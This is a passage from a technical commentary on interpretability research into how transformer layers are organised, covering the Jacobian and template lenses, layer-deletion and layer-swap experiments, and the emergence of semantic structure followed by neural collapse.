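The Jacobian lens finds what a model is disposed to say. This makes it useful for finding intermediate steps in reasoning, but it cannot show that meaning as a whole is concentrated in the middle layers. The lens mostly doesn't detect low-level grammar and bookkeeping. Nanda considers it a useful approximation and expects it to miss some concepts and detect some that aren't there. For instance, a concept that only one narrow part of the model uses may not have a direction that the lens can find.

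Some of the noise comes from averaging, because the original lens gives every position equal weight, including positions that produce very erratic Jacobians. In *Circuits Updates* (October 2026), Ayonrinde and Lindsey described a refinement called the J++ lens. It groups the vectors at each layer into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each cluster and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters with poor readouts. The result is still one matrix per layer, and it recovered intermediate steps more reliably than the original. If it also gives readable words at earlier layers, the middle band may start sooner than the first results suggested.

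Results from open models support the general pattern, though in less detail than those from Claude. Besides Nanda's replication and the Gemma example, Elie, in *J-space, open models*, reports the same three blocks of layers in Qwen3-1.7B. An AI agent ran most of Elie's experiments and wrote most of the text, so the figures need independent confirmation. One experiment tested how long a small change keeps affecting the output. In six models, at most a quarter of the change's effect on the current position reached the next one. The effect faded most slowly for changes in early layers, faster for those in the middle layers, and fastest for those in the last layers. This measure therefore doesn't show that the middle layers retain ideas for longer than other layers do.

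In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who helped develop global workspace theory, accept many of the parallels with the brain but also list differences. In people, information enters the workspace suddenly, and only three or four items fit at once. The theory also predicts dedicated neurons, whereas J-space uses the same units as everything else in the model. Finally, the theory relies on signals that keep circulating, but information passes through the model's layers once.

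Gurnee and colleagues added experiments after the first draft of this commentary. The test with mixed countries showed a sudden switch, and the word lists suggested a capacity much smaller than 25. Dehaene and Naccache are still unsure whether the limits resemble those of people. They suggest that successive layers and token-by-token generation may partly take the place of circulation. The comparison with people affects whether "workspace" is a good name, but the three bands of layers do not depend on it.

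### From single tokens to sentences

Many concepts have no token of their own. For "photosynthesis", the Jacobian lens can show only the fragment "phot". Gurnee and colleagues therefore also tried a template lens with about 12,700 words. For each word w, Claude wrote short passages that stopped just before w would appear. The researchers averaged the model's vectors at the end of these passages and calculated

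`t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ · (μ_w − μ)`

Here `μ_w` is the average vector for w, `μ` is the average vector over all words, Σ is the covariance of the vectors and λ is a small constant. The result is the direction that best separates contexts where the model is about to output w from other contexts. This method worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens, whereas the Jacobian lens did much worse on the longer ones. However, like the tuned lens, it sometimes produced the answer too early.

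Even a complete list of words doesn't show how they are related. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to a fact about spiders or a question about them. Natural language autoencoders address this by describing a vector in sentences. One copy of the language model writes a description of the vector, and a second copy reconstructs the vector from that description alone. Reinforcement learning trains both to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible. In three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative during training and could include, for example, a user's likely occupation when the text implied it.

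The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable. The two copies learn together, so the second can adapt to whatever the first writes, including claims that have no basis in the vector. Gurnee and colleagues tried to reduce this risk with an oracle lens, which also proposes phrases. A separate model, trained beforehand and then frozen, turns each phrase into a direction, and the reconstruction must be a weighted sum of these directions. In Haiku 4.5, the phrases explained 31% of the variance after rescaling, considerably less than a natural language autoencoder achieves. For a piece of faulty code, one phrase was "delete keys while iterating", which identifies the error more clearly than a list of separate words could.

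## Experiments that change layers, vectors or training

As earlier sections explained, finding information in a layer's vectors does not show that later layers use it. To test use, researchers intervene, which means they change something inside the model and check what it does differently. Most interventions on a trained model take one of these forms:

- skip a layer, or run two layers in the opposite order;
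- remove a direction u of length 1 from a vector, with `h' = h − (u · h) · u`;
- move a vector from one run of the model into another, as in the translation experiments.

Removing massive activations and swapping words with the Jacobian lens, both described earlier, were also interventions. Researchers can also train small models on artificial languages whose structure they know in advance.

### A property the model ignores

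Suppose a layer's vector has three numbers, and the first is 1 for sentences about the past and −1 for all others. A probe can tell the tense perfectly from the sign of that number. For one past-tense sentence, the vector is (1, 2, 1). The two possible next words have the rows (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) in the unembedding matrix, so their scores are 2 and 1, leaving out the final rescaling. Setting the first number to zero changes the vector to (0, 2, 1). The probe can then only guess the tense, but the scores are still 2 and 1, so the model wasn't using the tense to score these words.

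An intervention can also miss a property that the model does use. Suppose the first two numbers in a vector both encode tense, and the model writes "was" if their sum is positive. If each number is 1 for a past-tense sentence, removing either one leaves a sum of 1, so the output changes only if both are removed. *Decodability is Not Causality* cites earlier work that requires an intervention to be both complete (no copy of the property remains) and selective (nothing else changes).

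The same paper also tests whether the intervention is selective. Removing the features that mattered to both the truth classifier and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct took away only 5.7% of the vector's length on average, and the model still answered every question with "True" or "False". In a test with 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way, a more consistent shift than random damage would probably cause. Removing the features that mattered only to the classifier shifted the classifier's reading much more (0.24 versus 0.05) but changed fewer answers.

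Other models also show a gap between what probes can recover and what affects the output. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in one condition, a linear probe on the last layer found the right answer in 74% of the trials where the model answered wrongly, about 37 times the rate expected from guessing. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could often recover a concept's category from Qwen3 14B, but the directions they found had little effect on the words the model predicted. In two Llama models, similar directions did relatively well on both tests. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the opposite gap in image models, where moving some middle-layer vectors between runs changed the model's count of objects, although probes could barely read the count from those vectors.

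### Deleting and swapping layers

The four-stage account of transformer layers comes from Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. They took four GPT-2 and four Pythia models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and either skipped one layer or swapped two neighbouring ones. To measure the effect on the output, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

`KL = Σ p(y) · ln( p(y) / q(y) )`

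Here `p(y)` is the original probability of token y and `q(y)` is its probability after the change. The divergence is 0 if the probabilities stay the same. If the original probabilities of two tokens are 0.8 and 0.2 and the change makes both 0.5, the divergence is 0.19.

Lad and colleagues report that the models kept 72% to 95% of their original next-token accuracy when layers were skipped or swapped. The first layer was an exception, since skipping or swapping it left the model almost unable to predict the next token. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in Pythia but much less in GPT-2. The models tolerated both changes well in the layers between, where swapping did less harm than skipping. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had already found that only the first layer was crucial in a deletion test.

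The small effect of skipping one middle layer is consistent with the evidence that meaning is often clearest in the middle layers. Skipping a layer removes only what that layer would have added, and the residual stream keeps everything from before. If 20 layers each contribute a little to a representation, removing any one of them does little damage, even though the model depends on the 20 together.

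A harmless swap of two layers shows that neither depends much on the other's output, but not that they do the same job. For example, if one layer always adds the vector a to the hidden state h and the next always adds b, the result is h + a + b in either order, even if a and b are unrelated.

Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, tested whether one layer can replace another by copying its weights over the other's, which would give h + 2a in this example. In the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium, many layers between the 4th and the 13th could replace each other with little effect, but the first and last layers could not replace any other layer or be replaced. In Qwen3-8B, the two tests disagreed about which layers could be removed, and removing those chosen by the swap test did several times less damage. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two tests' choices worked about equally well.

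Garcia also used CKA, the measure of similarity between layers' vectors, to choose a layer to remove from Qwen3-8B. Removing it raised perplexity by 9.6%, compared with 2.5% for the layer chosen using the swap test. So a layer can matter to the output even if it barely changes the arrangement of the vectors.

### Four stages, or some other number

Lad and colleagues combined their interventions with other measurements and proposed four stages.

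| Stage | Proposed function | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joins nearby tokens into words and names | Severe damage from skipping or swapping; attention mostly on nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Builds up features from the context | Probes improve, but the logit lens shows little progress towards the next token |
| Prediction ensembling | Turns the features into candidates for the next token | Neurons that raise the scores of particular tokens appear about halfway and peak near 85% depth |
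| Residual sharpening | Removes features the model no longer needs and adjusts the prediction | Neurons that lower scores outnumber those that raise them; the last layer is often sensitive again |

The interventions mainly distinguish the two ends of the network from the middle. The evidence for a boundary between the feature engineering and prediction stages comes from probes, the logit lens and counts of neurons, so it has the weaknesses of those methods. The logit lens can miss much of what the early layers hold, as the previous section showed. Lad and colleagues call the boundaries fuzzy and warn that averages over many tokens can hide what happens to particular kinds of token. The later conference version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, keeps the four stages and again finds that interventions do the most damage at the two ends.

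Newer models also seem to change about halfway through their layers. According to *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models contribute much less to the residual stream than those in the first half, with a clear transition between the two. Skipping later layers also affects the output much less than skipping earlier ones. When the researchers fitted linear maps from a shallow model to a deeper one, layers at the same relative depth matched best. This suggests that each stage takes up more layers in deeper models, whereas Lombardo and colleagues found that the opening and closing phases keep roughly the same number of layers.

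In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) skipped or repeated every block of neighbouring layers in Qwen3-8B and measured accuracy on exam questions. They found boundaries at layers 6 and 25 of 36. Skipping or repeating blocks that included layers from both before and after layer 6 ruined accuracy, while skipping layers after layer 25 did little harm. Repeating a block around layers 18 to 22 improved accuracy without further training.

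Massive activations may explain the boundary at layer 6 more simply than a new stage of processing would. Westerhoff and colleagues count layers from zero, so their layer 6 is the seventh, where Sun and colleagues found that massive activations appear in this model. Skipping or repeating a block that includes this layer could disturb those activations. The gain from repeating layers may also be overstated, because Westerhoff and colleagues chose the best of many blocks. When they examined an earlier system that picks layers to skip or repeat for each question, they found that its gain came entirely from fixing the format of the answers.

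*Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) describes three stages instead of four: the model forms concepts, reasons with them and puts the result into words. Part of the evidence is that the model's representations of different questions in the same language become less similar in the early layers and more similar again near the output. The number of stages in both accounts depends partly on what researchers choose to measure, but the finding that the ends of the network differ from the middle is more robust.

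### From processing context to forming a prediction

A study from February 2026 located one change of role by intervening at different positions in the text. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B 144 problems such as "Four months from March is". At each layer, they tried two changes:

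- At the starting month, they added the difference between two months' average vectors, for instance to turn "March" into "May".
- At the last token, they added the difference between the average vectors of prompts that led to two different answers.

They then measured how much the new answer's score rose relative to the old answer's. Changing the starting month worked best in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and changing the last token worked best in the final third, with a sharp shift between the two in all three models.

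This follows partly from how attention works. The last token has to get the starting month from an earlier position, and after that, changing the month at the earlier position no longer affects the answer. The boundary may therefore mark where the model moves this information, and it could be at a different depth for another task. Haim and McNamee acknowledge that they tested only one kind of task.

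Haim and McNamee also examined 1,000 Wikipedia passages. For each pair of passages, they compared the angle and the Euclidean distance between two token vectors with how much the model's next-token predictions differed at those tokens. When the tokens were different words, the angle was unrelated to that difference in early layers but tracked it in the final third. Euclidean distance had no stable relation to it at any depth. Unlike the angle, Euclidean distance depends on the vectors' lengths, so they conclude that length reflects the token and its context, and that the angle reflects the prediction.

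To test this, they changed only the direction or only the length. Changing the direction of the last token's vector still worked in the final third of the layers, but changing lengths never worked. This is partly because these models rescale the vector before multiplying it by the unembedding matrix, so its length at the last layer has almost no effect on the output. In earlier layers, length matters mainly because later updates turn a long vector less than a short one.

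Changing only the direction at the starting month failed at every layer, which Haim and McNamee take as a sign that angles do not control predictions early on. But this intervention replaced the token's whole direction with an average, so it could have failed because it erased other information in the vector. The successful intervention added a difference to the vector and kept the rest.

### Rules in the middle layers

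*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (March 2026) argues that the middle layers turn particular words into abstract rules. Its geometric tests concern different things from its causal tests.

The geometric tests included the probes described earlier for abstract rules such as the pattern ABBA, which could appear as "cat dog dog cat" in one vocabulary and "oil pig pig oil" in another. These probes did best in the middle layers, where CKA between the two vocabularies was also highest and the last visible word became harder to recover. The main results come from Qwen3-8B, and the paper reports broadly the same results in four other models.

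The causal tests used school mathematics problems. In one, the researchers took what an earlier layer s had added, subtracted it from the input of a later layer l, and ran only layer l again. They measured how much that layer's update changed:

`D(s, l) = ‖Δ_l − Δ'_l‖ / ‖Δ_l‖`

where `Δ_l` is the original update and `Δ'_l` the new one. If an update of length 10 changes by a vector of length 3, D is 0.3. Removing what the middle layers had added tended to cause the largest changes. This may partly reflect the size of the additions, since removing a longer vector usually has a larger effect. Comparing each addition with a random vector of the same length would separate the two explanations.

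In another test, on Gemma 3 12B, the researchers ranked attention heads by how much information pairs of them carried jointly, compared with the information each head in the pair already had. They then switched off heads one after another. Accuracy fell most when they removed the highest-ranked heads, many of which were in the middle layers. It fell less when they removed random heads, and least when they removed the lowest-ranked heads.

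These results show that the middle layers and certain heads matter for mathematical reasoning, but not that the model uses the rule representation, because no test removed the rule and left the rest of the layer intact. A more direct test would change the layer's representation from ABBA to ABAB along the directions the probe found, then check whether the model continues the new pattern.

Output length may explain why the results also seem at odds with those of Lad and colleagues, who could skip a middle layer with little damage. They tested predictions one token at a time, whereas a mathematics solution can run to a hundred tokens or more. If each token had an independent 5% chance of changing, a 100-token solution would stay unchanged only 0.6% of the time. Many of those changes would be harmless, but one wrong number can make the answer wrong.

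### Dividing up a layer's update

In April 2026, Yoo (2026), in *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, asked how much of a layer's effect can be predicted from each token's vector alone:

`h_(l+1) = T(h_l) + r`

`T` is an approximation that treats each token separately, and `r` is the remaining error. For each chosen vector, Yoo finds its nearest neighbours at layer l and fits a simple map from them to their vectors at the next layer, so `T` can differ between regions of the space. `T`'s predicted update pointed in almost the same direction as the real update, while the error often pointed more than 60 degrees away from the real update.

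Yoo then replaced the layer's real output with the approximation and ran the remaining layers. The table gives the average rank correlation between the size of the error and the KL divergence in the model's output.

| Model | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.91 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.84 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.88 |
| DistilGPT2 | 0.32 |
| Mamba-130M | 0.61 |
| Mamba-370M | 0.87 |

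Yoo concludes that the error term holds most of the computation that matters for the output. The correlations support this only weakly, because a larger error usually changes a model's output more, whatever the error contains. For small errors in a fixed direction, doubling the error roughly quadruples the KL divergence. Yoo's conclusion would need evidence that `r` changes the output more than a random error of the same size does.

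In one of Yoo's comparisons, a small neural network used in place of the linear map had a slightly larger average error (0.43 instead of 0.41) but changed the output only about half as much, so the kind of error matters as well as its size. For the linear map, the correlation fell from 0.80 where the errors were small to 0.06 where they were large. Intermediate layers often had larger errors and weaker correlations, so the method is least informative about the layers where many studies place meaning. Also, `r` does not correspond exactly to attention, because T can learn what attention typically adds in similar contexts. The largest model tested had 1.4 billion parameters.

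### Semantic structure that appears and fades

Nobody knows exactly which texts should be close together in a model trained on ordinary text. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, avoided this problem by training small transformers on three artificial languages. In the simplest, the model had to label an input such as "768 Dark_Red Small_Circle" as "Red_Circle". The number is a meaningless identifier that occurs only once. Two colours and four shapes give eight labels, with 100 examples each.

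If the model represents color and shape, its vector for a red circle should be closer to its vector for a red square than to its vector for a blue square. But the training target treats all wrong labels alike. The theory of neural collapse predicts that examples with the same label will end up with the same vector and that the vectors for different labels will be equally far apart, so red circles would be no closer to red squares than to blue squares.

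Zhao and colleagues tracked the similarities between last-layer vectors during training and compared them with two predictions, that the vectors would reflect shared attributes and that they would be equally separated. The vectors first came to reflect the shared attributes, in some models almost perfectly. As training continued towards 10,000 passes through the data, this structure faded and the vectors moved towards equal separation. Both changes were stronger in larger models, so a lack of space in the vectors cannot have produced the semantic structure.

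The second language had simple sentences in which the categories of the subject and verb limited the choice of object. In the third, a word's position in a nested structure determined which category came last. Semantic structure again appeared early and weakened later, but in the third language it was still faintly visible at the end, especially in models with short vectors.

To explain this, Zhao and colleagues studied a simpler model that adds up one learned vector for each identifier, colour and shape and rescales the sum to length 1. They kept the direction for each label fixed. After one training step, the change in the sums for all examples is approximately

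`αη · W (I + m · BᵀB)`

with one column per label. `W` holds the label directions, `m` is the number of examples per label, and each entry of `BᵀB` counts the attributes that two labels share. The factors α and η only set the size of the step. The vector for "red" occurs in 400 examples and gets a push from each of them, while an identifier gets a push from only one. Shared attributes therefore dominate at first.

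With 100 examples per label and negligible starting vectors, the formula gives the following cosines after the first step. The last column gives the values after complete collapse.

| Pair | After the first step | After collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Two red circles | 1 | 1 |
| Red circle and red square | 0.43 | −0.14 |
| Red circle and blue circle | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Red circle and blue square | −0.71 | −0.14 |

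Sharing a colour has more effect here than sharing a shape because each colour covers half the examples and each shape only a quarter. Later in training, the loss can still fall if every vector moves closer to its own label's direction. The identifiers make this possible because each one can move a single example without affecting the others. Zhao and colleagues prove that the loss is lowest in the equally separated arrangement, but assume that training reaches it. Without the rescaling to length 1, semantic structure would remain even at the end of training.

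They also looked at every layer of the transformers. The arrangement by label was generally strongest near the output. In the first language, semantic structure could persist in early and intermediate layers after fading from the last one. In the other two, both kinds of structure were often strong in the upper layers. Training to predict a label therefore does not by itself produce semantic early layers and predictive late ones. However, the models had at most eight layers, so this does not rule out the late shift that Haim and McNamee found in much deeper models.

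It is uncertain how much of this applies to large language models. They are trained mostly on new text rather than on the same examples thousands of times, so they may never reach the late stage. Short contexts also recur with different next words, which could separately cause a model to place similar contexts close together. Complete collapse also requires at least about as many dimensions as labels, whereas a large model may have over 100,000 labels (the tokens in its vocabulary) and only a few thousand dimensions. The early mechanism, in which a feature that many texts share receives more training than a detail found in only one, may still apply.
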